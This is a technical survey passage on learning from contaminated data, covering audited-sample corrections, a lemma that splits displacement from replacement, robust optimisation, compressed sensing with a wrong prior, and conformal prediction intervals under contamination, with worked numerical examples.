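Clipping, trimming and filtering depend on bad records being unusual, but many are not. Gligić and Farahi (2026) tested this in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* by using the ingredients of concrete to predict its strength after 28 days. They contaminated the data with real measurements of concrete that had cured for at most 7 days, with the curing time deleted. Young concrete is weaker, but its ingredients and strengths fall within the usual range.

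Robust losses gave no protection. With 60% contamination, networks had test errors of about 0.76 when trained with squared loss and 0.77 with the Huber loss. Tukey's biweight, a loss that ignores very large errors, gave a higher test error of 0.95 because the contaminants inflated its estimate of the normal error size. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because networks trained with these losses would still fit the mixture of young and mature concrete. At 60%, the contaminants are also the majority, so nothing in the data alone shows that the minority is the target.

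Gligić and Farahi add a small *audited sample*, a random selection of records that an expert checks. They assume that every record already has a rough score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be genuine, perhaps from an automated filter. For any quantity g, they estimate its total over the genuine records as

sum of score × g over all n records + (n/a) × sum of (true status − score) × g over the a audited records,

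where the true status is 1 for a genuine record and 0 for junk. Suppose a filter accepts 950 of 1,000 records, and an audit of 100 finds that it wrongly accepted five and wrongly rejected one. With g = 1, the estimated number of genuine records is 950 + 10 × (1 − 5) = 910. Averaged over the random choice of records to audit, the estimate is correct however bad the scores are. Poor scores only make it noisier.

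The method applies this correction to *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between two distributions computed from the average similarity of pairs of records. It then trains a model to match the genuine part of the data instead of the whole mixture. The table gives averages over 200 simulations of a regression with clustered outliers, in which the true intercept was 1 and the true slope was 2.

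| Method | Estimated slope | Error in intercept and slope together |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.92 | 1.45 |
| Huber loss | 1.32 | 0.89 |
| Tukey's biweight | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, uncorrected | 2.15 | 0.26 |
| Audited records only | 1.99 | 0.17 |
| Corrected with the audit | 2.00 | 0.11 |

Uncorrected maximum mean discrepancy cut the error to 0.26, so most of the improvement over robust losses did not depend on the audit. Training on only the audited records gave an error of 0.17, and the correction reduced that by about a third, even though the scores ranked a genuine record above a contaminant only 66% of the time. On the concrete data, with 20% of the training records audited, the corrected network's test error was 0.58 at 60% contamination. Gligić and Farahi claim that this was the lowest error among methods trained on the full data, which excludes training on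 the audited records alone.

An audit can bring the error below the floor derived earlier because it supplies information that contamination hid. When 1% of the records are 10 and the rest are 0, the values alone don't reveal whether the tens are genuine, but an expert can find out by checking a few of them. A random audit is an inefficient way to find the tens, since an audit of 100 records has a 37% chance of missing them all. If the tens are junk and every record starts with a score of 1, the corrected mean after an audit of a records has a standard error of about 1/√a. Reducing this to 0.05, the floor without an audit, takes about 400 audited records. The guarantee also requires that the audit be random and free of mistakes, so it does not cover an attacker whose records can fool the expert.

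## Combining displacement and replacement in one guarantee

A sensor may read slightly wrong all day and occasionally transmit arbitrary values. A guarantee for such data has to treat the slightly shifted records separately from the arbitrary ones, then add the effects of the two.

### The splitting lemma

A limit on the average displacement is enough to make this separation. If W_p(P, P̃) ≤ ρ, then for every δ between 0 and 1 there are distributions with

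P = (1−δ)P′ + δP″, P̃ = (1−δ)P̃′ + δP̃″ and W_∞(P′, P̃′) ≤ ρ/δ^(1/p).

All but a fraction δ of each distribution can therefore be matched within r = ρ/δ^(1/p). The proof takes three steps.

1. Take the coupling π with the smallest average p-th power of the distance, so that E_π[d(Z, Z̃)^p] ≤ ρ^p.
2. By Markov's inequality, Pr_π(d(Z, Z̃) > r) ≤ ρ^p/r^p = δ.
3. Pairs no more than r apart therefore carry at least 1−δ of the mass. Keep exactly 1−δ of it. The clean ends of the kept pairs, rescaled to total 1, form P′, and the observed ends form P̃′. The remaining mass forms P″ and P̃″.

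*Instance-Optimal Compressed Sensing via Posterior Sampling* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this lemma for the application described below. It sets aside 2δ instead of δ because it also discards the mass that a finite set of balls does not cover.

In Lévy–Prokhorov notation, the lemma is LP_r(P, P̃) ≤ (W_p(P, P̃)/r)^p, which for p = 1 is the inclusion between contamination models noted earlier. A small LP_w does not bound W_p in general, because the mass that moves farther than w can move any distance. If no two records are more than D apart, however, LP_w ≤ ε implies W_p^p ≤ w^p + εD^p.

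Now suppose LP_w(P, P̃) ≤ ε, and split the mass in the same way with ε in place of δ. Moving P′ to P̃′ and leaving P″ where it is produces an intermediate distribution

M = (1−ε)P̃′ + εP″.

It satisfies W_∞(P, M) ≤ w and TV(M, P̃) ≤ ε. Every fault in the combined model is therefore a displacement followed by a replacement, and a learner with a stability constant for each has the guarantee

change in prediction ≤ K_W·w + K_TV·ε.

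Nobody observes M, so both constants must hold for every distribution M might be. Only a fraction 1−ε of the mass moves on the way to M, so if K_W comes from a W_1 bound, (1−ε)w can replace w.

The guarantee from adversarial training extends in the same way. With probability at least 1−ε, the coupling puts a clean record within w of its observed partner, and otherwise the classifier makes at most one error on it. Hence

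clean error rate ≤ adversarial error rate on observed data at radius w + ε.

This helps when the displacement has no known maximum. If W_1 ≤ 0.0001, the splitting lemma allows a displacement radius of 0.02 and adds half a percentage point to the bound on the replaced fraction.

A larger δ shortens the radius but treats more mass as replaced. Minimising K_W·ρ/δ^(1/p) + K_TV·δ over δ gives a bound of order ρ^(p/(p+1)). For p = 1 the bound is 2√(K_W·K_TV·ρ), so reducing the average displacement a hundredfold lowers it only tenfold. If a learner already has a bound proportional to W_1, it is better to apply that bound directly. Splitting is worthwhile when the available theorem requires a bound on W_∞, or when the analyst knows more about the fault than its average size.

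### Both faults in the running example

Suppose contamination lowers the labels at x = 1 and raises them at x = −1, by 0.1 for 99% of the records and by 50 for the other 1%. The average of xy falls by 0.099 + 0.5 = 0.599, with about five-sixths of the fall due to the 1%. The slope therefore falls by 0.599/1.5 = 0.399, from 0.533 to 0.134.

Clipping the labels to [−1, 1] before training removes most of the change in slope. The ordinary labels, now 0.7 and −0.7, are already in this range and stay the same. A bad label at x = 1 becomes −1 instead of −49.2, so it is 1.8 below its clean value of 0.8. The slope therefore changes by (0.099 + 0.018)/1.5 = 0.078.

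The table compares the actual change with three bounds. The inputs stay fixed here, so the distances include only moves between records with the same input. The combined bound uses w = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. W_1 is 0.599, and the total variation distance is 1.

| Learner | Actual change in slope | Combined bound | Bound from W_1 alone | Bound from total variation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.399 | None | 0.399 | None |
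| Squared loss, clipped labels | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.399 | 1.33 |
| Huber loss | 0.075 | 0.238 | 1.20 | 4 |

Squared loss without clipping has no combined bound, because an arbitrary label can have an unlimited effect. With clipping, the combined bound is almost exact. It is slightly too large because it allows a bad label to move across the whole interval from −1 to 1, a distance of 2 instead of 1.8. For the Huber loss, the combined bound is three times the actual change, while the W_1 bound is sixteen times the actual change.

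Clipping does not improve the bound if the analyst knows only W_1. Contamination with the same W_1 could have lowered every label at x = 1 by 0.599, to 0.201, and raised the others to match. All of these labels lie inside the permitted range, so clipping would leave them unchanged and the slope would still change by 0.399. To get a tighter bound from clipping, the analyst has to know how the displacement is spread over the records.

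With W_1 = 0.599 and δ = 0.01, the splitting lemma gives a radius of 59.9, even though 99% of the labels moved by only 0.1. The lemma has to cover every arrangement with the same W_1, including one where 1% of the labels move by 59.9 and the rest don't move. Using W_2, which is about 5.0, lowers the radius only to about 50. No larger p brings it below 50, because the bad labels alone make W_p at least 50·0.01^(1/p).

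Finding w and ε directly is therefore much better. The matching test used to compute W_∞ gives the unmatched share at any threshold, although sampling error affects it too. Knowledge of the instrument can also help. Suppose a sensor adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.01, so that W_2 is at most 0.01. The lemma allows up to 11% of readings to move farther than 0.03, but with normal noise only 0.27% do.

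### Learning when both faults are present

The combined bound requires a learner that is stable under both displacement and replacement. Several groups have instead designed learners to handle both at once, and their error bounds show whether the errors from the two simply add or whether each kind of contamination increases the error caused by the other.

An adversary who can both displace and replace data may also do only one, so no method can guarantee an error below the larger of the minimum errors for displacement alone and replacement alone. That larger error is at least half the sum of the two, so a method whose error equals the sum is within a factor of two of the best possible.

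Bennouna and Van Parys choose the model with the smallest worst-case average loss over all distributions that could lie behind the observed one. They enlarge this set to allow for sampling error. Without the enlargement, the worst case has a simple form. For each observed record, take the largest loss within distance w of it, as in adversarial training. An adversary gains most by replacing the records where this number is smallest, so the worst-case average loss is

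(1−ε) × (average over the 1−ε share of records where the number is largest) + ε × (largest possible loss).

If the true w and ε are within the assumed limits, this bounds the average loss on clean data. The average includes the effect of displacement, and a separate term covers replacement. But the bound is infinite if the loss has no maximum. And if the maximum is the same for every model, the learner may keep the outliers and ignore good records, as in the test-time method that Li and colleagues criticised.

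*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) adds the assumption that the clean distribution belongs to a family G, such as the distributions with variance at most 1 in every direction. It defines the outlier-robust distance W_p^ε(P, P̃) as the smallest W_p distance after replacing a fraction ε of one of the distributions. For p = ∞, bounding this distance by w is equivalent to LP_w ≤ ε, and for finite p the bound limits the average displacement instead of the maximum. The learner minimises the worst average loss over distributions in G that are within ρ of the observed one in this distance.

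The family keeps the set small. Two members of G that are both close to the observed distribution share most of their mass after small moves. The remaining mass can't lie too far out if the distributions are resilient, in the sense defined earlier but measured in W_1 instead of by the mean. Any two distributions in the set are therefore within

τ = 2ρ/(1−ε) + 2·(resilience of G at 2ε)

of each other in ordinary W_1. The clean distribution is in the set, so the chosen model's clean loss is at most its worst-case loss. That is at most the worst-case loss of the best model, since the learner minimises this quantity. If the best model's loss has slope at most L in the data, its worst-case loss exceeds its clean loss by at most L·τ. The chosen model's clean loss is then within L·τ of the best possible.

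With d coordinates and variance at most 1 in every direction, τ is of order ρ + √(dε). If the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, it is of order ρ + ε√(d + ln(1/ε)). For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the replacement terms are 1 and 0.10, before constant factors. Nietert and colleagues also prove a version for W_2 and smooth losses. Under bounded variance alone, the replacement term in that version doesn't shrink as ε does, because a tiny fraction of the clean records may account for a fixed share of the variance.

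A learner can also try to recover the clean distribution itself. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, measure the error by projecting the estimated and clean distributions onto k dimensions and taking the largest W_1 distance over all such projections. Setting k = 1 makes the task about as hard as estimating a mean, and k = d compares the full distributions. When the clean variance is at most 1 in every direction, their error is of order

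√(kε) + ρ

plus a sampling error that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/max(k, 2)). With enough data, no method can improve on the first two terms by more than a constant factor. The replacement term grows with k because the variance limit allows a fraction ε of the clean mass to lie at distance √(k/ε) in k dimensions, and mistaking that mass for junk costs ε·√(k/ε) = √(kε) in W_1. The displacement term does not grow with k.

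When records are only displaced, the observed data are already an optimal estimate of the clean distribution, and when they are only replaced, a standard filter is enough. When both happen, the ideal procedure deletes a fraction ε of the observed mass, chosen so that the remainder is as close as possible in W_2 to some distribution with variance at most 1 in every direction. The remainder itself may exceed this variance limit, which allows for displaced records. Finding it exactly is intractable, so Nietert and colleagues approximate the distance by the excess variance, summed over the directions where the variance is above 1, and filter in several directions at once.

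They then use the estimate to train a model. Suppose the loss depends on only k linear combinations of the coordinates. Minimising the worst-case loss over an ordinary W_1 ball around the estimate gives an excess loss proportional to the k-dimensional error, even though the clean distribution may lie outside the ball, so the sampling error depends on k instead of the much larger d.

Li and colleagues study a different sequence, in which replacement contaminates the training data and displacement occurs after training. They consider generalised linear models, which apply a convex loss of bounded slope to a linear score. The worst-case loss of these models over a W_1 ball around the clean distribution is the average clean loss plus a penalty proportional to ρ and the size of the parameters. Contamination doesn't affect the penalty, so the learner only has to estimate the average robustly. Their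 efficient algorithm estimates the whole objective to within order √ε when the clean data have bounded covariance.

| Work | What the bound limits | Cost of displacement | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennouna and Van Parys | Average loss on clean data | Each record's loss rises to the worst within w | ε times the largest loss |
| Nietert and colleagues, on optimisation | Clean loss above the best possible | Order ρ | Order √(dε) |
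| Nietert and colleagues, on distribution learning | W_1 error in k-dimensional projections | Order ρ | Order √(kε) |
| Li and colleagues | Error in the worst-case objective | A known penalty proportional to ρ | Order √ε |

In all four cases, the guarantee adds a term for displacement to a term for replacement. In every row except the first, only the replacement term depends on what the analyst can assume about the tails of the clean data.

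### Reconstructing signals with the wrong prior

The work of Jalal and colleagues shows how the lemma is used in a complete proof, and how large the resulting constants can be. *Compressed sensing* reconstructs a signal, such as an image, from fewer measurements than the signal has coordinates. The measurements are

y = Ax + noise,

where A is a random matrix with m rows. Here m counts measurements. The entries of A have variance 1/m, and the noise vector has length about σ. Many signals fit the same measurements, so the method needs a prior, a distribution that describes which signals are likely.

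Suppose true signals follow P and a generative model has learned the prior P̃, perhaps from contaminated images. *Posterior sampling* draws the reconstruction x̂ from the distribution of signals given y under P̃. We want to know how much more often it fails than in the matched case, where the signals follow P̃.

If W_∞(P, P̃) ≤ w, then for every distance t

Pr(error ≥ t + w) ≤ e^(−Ω(m)) + exp(4w(w + 2σ)m/(2σ²)) · Pr(error ≥ t in the matched case).

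The term e^(−Ω(m)) shrinks exponentially with m. The proof compares the measurements of a true signal with those of a nearby signal from the prior.

1. Couple each true signal x with a signal z from P̃ at most w away. If x̂ is at least t + w from x, it is at least t from z.
2. Except with probability e^(−Ω(m)), the random matrix puts Ax and Az at most 2w apart, and the noise has length at most 2σ.
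3. In that case, the squared distance from y to Az exceeds the squared distance from y to Ax by at most (2w)² + 2·(2σ)·(2w) = 4w(w + 2σ).
4. Normal noise has a density proportional to exp(−m·(squared distance)/(2σ²)). Any such y is therefore at most exp(4w(w + 2σ)m/(2σ²)) times as likely to come from x as from z, and the same factor limits the increase in the probability of failure.

The argument needs W_∞ because the displacement appears in an exponent. A few signals that moved far would dominate the average of the exponential, and bounding the average displacement doesn't prevent this.

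### What the exponent demands

When w = σ, the factor is e^(6m). The bound is useful only if failure in the matched case is rarer than e^(−6m), and the proof achieves this by tolerating larger errors. Suppose N balls of radius η cover the prior and m is at least 4·ln N. In the matched case, an error above (c + 1)η + cσ then has probability at most

4·(c/(4e²))^(−m/4).

Multiplying by the factor from the lemma still gives a small number only if c > 4·exp(2 + 8w(w + 2σ)/σ²).

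| Displacement w | Factor from the lemma | Smallest c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | e^(0.04m) | 35 |
| 0.1σ | e^(0.42m) | 159 |
| 0.5σ | e^(2.5m) | 650,000 |
| σ | e^(6m) | 7.8 × 10¹¹ |

At w = σ, the theorem bounds the error by about 8 × 10¹¹ times the noise, which is vacuous for any ordinary signal. Taking more measurements barely helps, because the factor from the lemma also grows exponentially with m. Even when m is far larger than ln N, the same proof works only if c is above 4.8 million.

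Deliberately adding noise to the measurements improves the bound, because the exponent depends on the ratio of w to σ. If w = σ, adding normal noise until the total noise has length 10σ, and accounting for it in the sampler, lowers c to 159. The error bound becomes about 1,600σ plus 160η, which is still large but hundreds of millions of times smaller than the bound without added noise.

Splitting extends the theorem to W_p. If W_p(P, P̃) ≤ ρ, then by the lemma, most true signals can be matched with signals from the prior within distance w = ρ/δ^(1/p). Jalal and colleagues count every unmatched true signal as a failure and apply the W_∞ lemma to the rest. The total failure probability is at most 2δ + 2e^(−Ω(m)). The required number of measurements is proportional to the logarithm of the number of balls of radius η needed to cover all but a fraction δ of the signals. This number of balls can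 be finite even if the signals fill the whole space.

The theorem requires ρ to be at most of order σδ^(1/p). For δ = 0.01, a W_1 distance of 0.01σ or a W_2 distance of 0.1σ gives w = σ, with the enormous constant. Reducing c to 159 requires distances ten times smaller. The simplest version of the theorem assumes only W_1 ≤ σ and guarantees success with 97% probability, up to a universal constant. Under that assumption, matched signals can be 100σ apart when δ = 0.01, and the proof gives a constant above e^81,600.

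The two unmatched parts have different effects. True signals that the prior omits can add up to 2δ to the failure probability. Junk in the prior does almost no harm, because the measurements usually rule out junk that is far from the true signal, and reconstructing junk that is close to it causes little error. Junk affects the bound only through a factor of 1/(1−2δ).

This tolerance depends on drawing the reconstruction at random. A common alternative chooses the most likely signal. Suppose 1% of the prior's mass is on one blank image and the rest is spread continuously. The blank image then has infinite density, so this method returns it for every measurement. Jalal and colleagues use this mixture as an extreme example of how the method fails. Contamination that adds identical blank files to a training set could produce such a mixture.

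In the experiments on face photographs with 196,608 pixel values each, approximate posterior sampling reconstructed images more accurately than the most-likely-signal method when there were fewer than about 35,000 measurements. The experiments use one trained model per dataset and don't vary its distance from the true distribution, so they support the method but don't test the robustness bound.

### Measurements reduced to signs

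Ma, Wu and Liu extend this result in *Recovery Guarantees for Posterior Sampling of One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (October 2026), replacing the exponential factor with a much smaller one. They study sensors that record only the sign of each noisy measurement. Signs don't reveal a signal's length, so the paper assumes every signal has length 1 and measures error as the angle between the true signal and the reconstruction, divided by 180 degrees.

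The proof again splits the mass and couples nearby signals. But instead of bounding the likelihood ratio at its worst, it bounds an average of a power of the ratio, a quantity related to the *Rényi divergence*. If coupled signals are at most r apart in Euclidean distance, then for any λ up to the smaller of 1 and σ²/(3r²), the probability of failure is at most

(1 − λ(1+λ)r²/σ²)^(−m/(2(1+λ))) · (matched failure probability)^(λ/(1+λ)).

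For r = 0.1σ and λ = 1, the factor is e^(0.005m), compared with e^(0.42m) in the linear theorem. However, the bound contains the square root of the matched failure probability, which is larger than the probability itself.

The inequality also holds for linear measurements, because its proof compares the measurements before the sensor reduces them to signs. Substituting it into the linear argument at w = σ, with λ = 1/3, lowers the required c from 7.8 × 10¹¹ to about 1,000. Most of the original constant therefore came from how Jalal and colleagues bounded the likelihood ratio, not from the mismatch.

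With sign measurements, the sampler can distinguish two signals only by how often their signs disagree. Let Δ be the gap between the expected share of disagreements for a signal just outside the tolerated error and for one close to the truth. The number of measurements must grow as 1/Δ², and the splitting radius must be at most of order σΔ.

These conditions are strict. For example, with σ = 0.5, an error tolerance of about 27 degrees, a near radius of 9 degrees and a far radius of 18 degrees, Δ is 0.021, and the theorem requires coupled signals to be within 0.25 degrees of each other. With δ = 0.01, the splitting lemma guarantees this only if the W_1 distance between the true signals and the prior is at most 0.0025 degrees. An analyst who could show directly that 99% of the signals match within 0.25 degrees would not need the W_1 distance to be so small.

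Ma and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a fixed noise level, any reliable method needs a number of measurements at least proportional to the logarithm of the covering number, so the dependence on the prior's complexity is close to optimal. The factor 1/Δ² does not appear in the lower bound, so it may or may not be necessary.

They test an approximate sampler on faces and everyday photographs. On the faces, with one sign for every 16 pixel values, the sampler reached a signal-to-noise score of 23.0 decibels, against 21.9 for the best competing method. All the methods used the same pretrained image model, so the comparison measures how well the samplers work, not how well they tolerate a wrong prior.

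## Keeping prediction intervals valid

A prediction interval should contain the true label at its stated rate. Limiting how much contamination changes predictions or average loss doesn't guarantee this, because conformal prediction sets the interval's width from a percentile of the model's errors, which contamination can also shift.

### Split conformal prediction

The split version of the method divides the data into a training part and a calibration part. For a coverage target of 1−α, it works as follows:

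1. Fit a predictor f on the training part.
2. Compute a *score* for each of the n calibration records, usually the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the cutoff q, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up.
4. For a new input x, report the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

If the calibration records and the new record are independent draws from one distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the n+1 scores. It is therefore one of the k smallest with probability k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α. With 999 calibration records and a 90% target, k is 900. The coverage guarantee holds for any f, so a bad predictor makes the intervals wide but does not reduce their coverage below the target.

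The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration samples and new records. With 99 calibration records, the coverage from any one calibration sample varies around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Coverage can also be lower for some kinds of input than for others.

### Contamination of each part

Contamination changes the predictor if it is in the training part and the cutoff if it is in the calibration part. In the running example, the clean slope is 0.533 and every clean score is 0.267. If 1% of the training labels shift by 50 in the direction that flattens the slope, the slope falls to 0.2 and the scores of clean calibration records rise to 0.6. The interval becomes more than twice as wide but still covers every clean label.

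Now suppose the training part is clean and every calibration label shifts by 0.1 towards zero. The scores fall to 0.167, and the resulting interval covers no clean labels because all the clean scores lie just above the new cutoff. If 1% of the calibration labels shift by 50 instead, the 90th percentile of the scores stays at 0.267 and the interval does not change, even though this fault did the most damage to the slope.

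An analyst with only a few trusted records should consider saving them for calibration. Calibrating on them keeps coverage valid whatever happened to the training data, provided nobody chose the training contamination after seeing the trusted records.

### How far a quantile can move

Suppose contamination replaced m of the n calibration records and moved the scores of the others by at most w. Then

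clean k-th smallest score ≤ observed (k+m)-th smallest score + w.

At most m of the k+m smallest observed scores belong to replaced records, so at least k belong to records whose clean score is at most w above the observed one. At least k clean scores therefore lie at or below the right-hand side, so the inequality holds.

When m = 0, the inequality reduces to the fact that moving every score by at most w moves any quantile by at most w. When w = 0, it bounds the effect of replacing scores, which changes the quantile's level by the replaced fraction. An interval that uses the right-hand side as its cutoff contains the interval that clean calibration records would have given, so its coverage is at least as high. This holds even if an adversary inspects the calibration records before choosing which to replace.

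For 90% coverage with 2% replacement and a displacement of 0.1, the cutoff is the 92nd percentile of the observed scores plus 0.1. With 999 records, that percentile is the 920th smallest score. If the observed errors are standard normal, the 90th percentile of their absolute values is 1.645 and the 92nd is 1.751, so the corrected cutoff is 1.851 and the interval is 12.5% longer than the uncorrected one. If there was no contamination, the corrected interval covers 93.6% of labels instead of 90%. Without the correction, coverage could be as low as 85.8%.

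Once the replaced fraction reaches α, no observed score is large enough to serve as the corrected cutoff, so only an infinite interval has guaranteed coverage.

### From displaced data to displaced scores

In this calculation, w is how far scores move, while a contamination model usually limits how far records move. If the score changes by at most K per unit of movement in a record, a W_∞ distance of w between datasets becomes a distance of at most K·w between their scores, and the replaced fraction stays the same. For the absolute error of a predictor with slope s, K is √(1 + s²) if movement is measured in Euclidean distance, or 1 if only labels move. In the running example, √(1 + s²) is 1.13.

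Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, study both faults together when they occur between calibration and use. The calibration data are clean, and the test data come from some other distribution within the Lévy–Prokhorov limits. They prove that the largest possible (1−α)-quantile of the test scores is exactly the (1−α+ε)-quantile of the calibration scores plus w. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the calibration scores, the lowest possible coverage at a cutoff q is F(q − w) − ε. An adversary approaches both worst cases by raising every score by w and then moving a fraction ε of the mass from just below the cutoff to just above it.

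The distance is symmetric, so the same formulas apply when the calibration data are contaminated and the test data are clean. Sampling lowers the guaranteed coverage only slightly. With 1,000 calibration records, the theorem guarantees 89.9% coverage for the 92nd percentile plus 0.1, and using the 921st score instead of the 920th restores the guarantee to 90%.

Aolaritei and colleagues tested classifiers on MNIST and ImageNet with a 90% coverage target. Each label's score is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives it, and the prediction set contains every label whose score is below the cutoff. They added random noise to each pixel of the test images and changed 1% to 5% of the test labels. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while the corrected version stayed valid in every setting. A competing method based on an f-divergence also stayed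 valid after tuning for each setting, but its prediction sets on MNIST were significantly larger.

These results don't fully verify the guarantee, because K is hard to find for a neural network. An estimate of K over the whole input space gave a loose bound, so Aolaritei and colleagues set K to 2, which worked in all their tests. But random noise rarely pushes an image in the direction that raises its score most, so a deliberate displacement of the same size might need a larger K.

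An experiment on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, used images from familiar cameras for calibration and images from new ones for testing. The right w and ε for such a change are unknown. The settings that gave 90% coverage produced prediction sets of about 7 of the 182 possible classes, but finding those settings required labelled images from the new cameras. The paper leaves estimating w and ε automatically to future work.

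A limit on the average displacement protects coverage much less. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use the bound

change in coverage ≤ √(2b·W_1),

where W_1 is the distance between the two distributions of scores and b is the highest density of the calibration scores. The square root appears because a small budget can go entirely to scores near the cutoff. Changing coverage by g means moving a mass g across the cutoff. If the density is at most b, that mass extends at least g/b from the cutoff, so moving it costs at least g²/(2b). For standard normal errors and W_1 = 0.1, the bound allows coverage to change by 40 percentage points. If instead no score moves farther than 0.1, coverage at the 90th percentile falls by at most 2.2 points.

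Xu and colleagues use their bound as a training objective. They reweight the calibration data and train the model to bring the score distributions closer together. This reduced coverage gaps to 3.2% across six datasets, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. These results were measured under shift at deployment, and some shifts could do more harm.

### Calibration data from a mixture

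Huber's mixture model allows a much smaller correction than arbitrary replacement does. Clarkson, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination*, took the first step here. They assume that the calibration records follow such a mixture and that the new record is clean. Ordinary conformal prediction then covers new draws from the mixture with probability at least 1−α. Since

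mixture coverage = (1−ε) × clean coverage + ε × contaminant coverage,

clean coverage can differ from the target by at most ε times the largest gap between the cumulative distribution functions of the clean and contaminating scores, plus 1/(n+1) on the high side. That gap is at most 1, so 2% contamination costs at most two percentage points.

Whether contamination makes coverage too high or too low depends on the size of the contaminating scores. Large scores raise the cutoff, which widens the intervals and pushes coverage above the intended level, while small ones lower it. In a simulated regression with clean errors of standard deviation 1, average coverage went from too low to too high as the standard deviation of the contaminating errors rose past about 1. Wrong class labels tend to have large scores. On CIFAR-10N, a set of images with real labelling mistakes, Clarkson and colleagues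 found that ordinary conformal prediction could cover far more clean labels than intended. Their adjusted method for classifiers reduced the excess coverage and gave smaller prediction sets.

The two-point limit is too pessimistic for a mixture. The contaminant's coverage can't exceed 1, so the identity above gives

clean coverage ≥ (1−α−ε)/(1−ε),

which is 89.8% for α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02. To restore 90%, it is enough to run the method with α(1−ε) in place of α, which here means the 90.2nd percentile instead of the 92nd. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, credit this correction to Barber and colleagues and prove that no smaller one works for every pair of clean and contaminating distributions.

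Mixture contamination needs a smaller correction because it doesn't remove particular clean records. An adversary who can choose which records to replace could swap the largest 2% of scores for small ones, lowering the cutoff to the clean 88th percentile. Using the 90.2nd percentile therefore keeps the intervals valid when junk records arrive independently of the clean ones, but not when a fault removes the hardest cases.

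### How contamination changes the interval's length

Zhang and colleagues show that the same two extremes give the exact range of interval lengths. A mixture shortens the interval most when all contaminating scores are zero, and lengthens it most when they are all very large. The table applies their formulas to uncorrected intervals, assuming standard normal errors, a 90% target and an unlimited calibration sample.

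| Contaminated share of calibration data | Smallest cutoff | Largest cutoff | Coverage of clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 90% |
| 2% | 1.635 | 1.741 | 89.8% to 91.8% |
| 5% | 1.620 | 1.938 | 89.5% to 94.7% |
| 9% | 1.599 | 2.543 | 89.0% to 98.9% |
| 10% | 1.593 | No limit | 88.9% to 100% |

Coverage barely falls even at 10%, but the interval can become uselessly long.

To include the training part, Zhang and colleagues compare the fitted interval with the one an analyst would get from unlimited clean data. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the contaminated fractions of the two parts and n₁ and n₂ their sizes. For large samples, the cutoffs of the two intervals differ by at most

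a + L·(ε₁ + √(ln n₁/n₁)) + [ε₂(1−α) + √(ln(2/γ)/(2n₂)) + 2/n₂] / ((1−ε₂)·r)

with probability close to 1−γ. Here a is the largest error in the predictor's output that comes from fitting it to a finite clean sample, and r is the lowest density of the clean scores near the cutoff. The interval's length changes by twice this amount.

The middle term depends on the assumption that replacing k of the learner's n training records moves every prediction by at most Lk/n. Each calibration score, and therefore the cutoff, then also moves by at most Lk/n. The logarithm accounts for the chance that the mixture contaminates more than a fraction ε₁ of the sample.

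Zhang and colleagues prove that the assumption holds for linear quantile regression with the penalty ½λ‖θ‖² and inputs of length at most B. For median regression, L is B²/λ, so halving λ doubles the possible effect of training contamination. The proof divides a bounded gradient by the curvature of the penalty, as in the stability bounds for regularised learners. The assumption therefore also holds for kernel methods with a bounded kernel, a fixed penalty and a convex loss of bounded slope, including support vector machines with the hinge or Huber loss.

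Ridge regression with unbounded labels does not qualify, because one record can move its predictions by any amount. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training record, also fails, because replacing one record can change its prediction by the full range of the labels, however large n is. The one-unit neural network described earlier fails too, because its best solution can change abruptly.

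The last term of the bound is larger when the clean scores are sparser near the cutoff. With standard normal errors and ε₂ = 0.02, the contamination part of this term is about 0.105, close to the exact worst case of 0.096. At ε₂ = 0.09 it is about 2.8, three times the exact value, because the bound uses the lowest density over a range that extends far into the tail. Clarkson and colleagues had earlier bounded the average change in the cutoff by the product of ε₂, the W_1 distance between clean and contaminating scores, and a factor that grows as √n₂. This factor is about 42 with 1,000 calibration records, and their bound is infinite for contaminants without a finite mean.

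Zhang and colleagues also study a simple model where the learner only estimates a centre. They prove that, for intervals built by the standard split method with absolute errors, no predictor can improve on the rate of their bound by more than a constant factor.

The simulations used 5,000 training records and 5,000 calibration records, and every contaminated record was identical, with a label of −80. The prediction interval's length moved steadily away from its clean value as training contamination grew, and changed sharply as calibration contamination neared 10%. Tests on four real datasets contaminated only the calibration data, with less extreme faults such as shifted means and heavy-tailed noise. On the Abalone data, the change in length was smaller than that from a point mass of very high scores at most contamination levels up to 10%, though the difference varied widely with the type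 of fault.

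## Checking a bound against contaminated training runs

A bound can fail because one of its assumptions is false, for instance if the analyst set the stability constant too low. It can also be valid but too loose to be useful. An analyst can check for both problems by contaminating trusted data, retraining, and comparing the change in the model with the bound.

### Designing the test

1. Before training anything, write down the quantity that the bound limits, the distance it uses, and its value for each w and ε in the test.
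2. Make contaminated copies of a trusted dataset. Edit records in place, so that every other record keeps its position.
3. Train one model on the trusted data and one on each copy, with the same architecture, starting parameters, record order, number of steps and learning rates.
4. Increase w with ε at zero, then ε with w at zero, then both together.
5. Measure the change on the same clean test inputs and compare it with the bound.
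6. Repeat with several random seeds.

Adding bad records to a dataset instead of editing existing ones also lengthens training, which can itself change the model. A useful control replaces the same records with new clean ones. Any change in the resulting model comes from using different records, not contamination.

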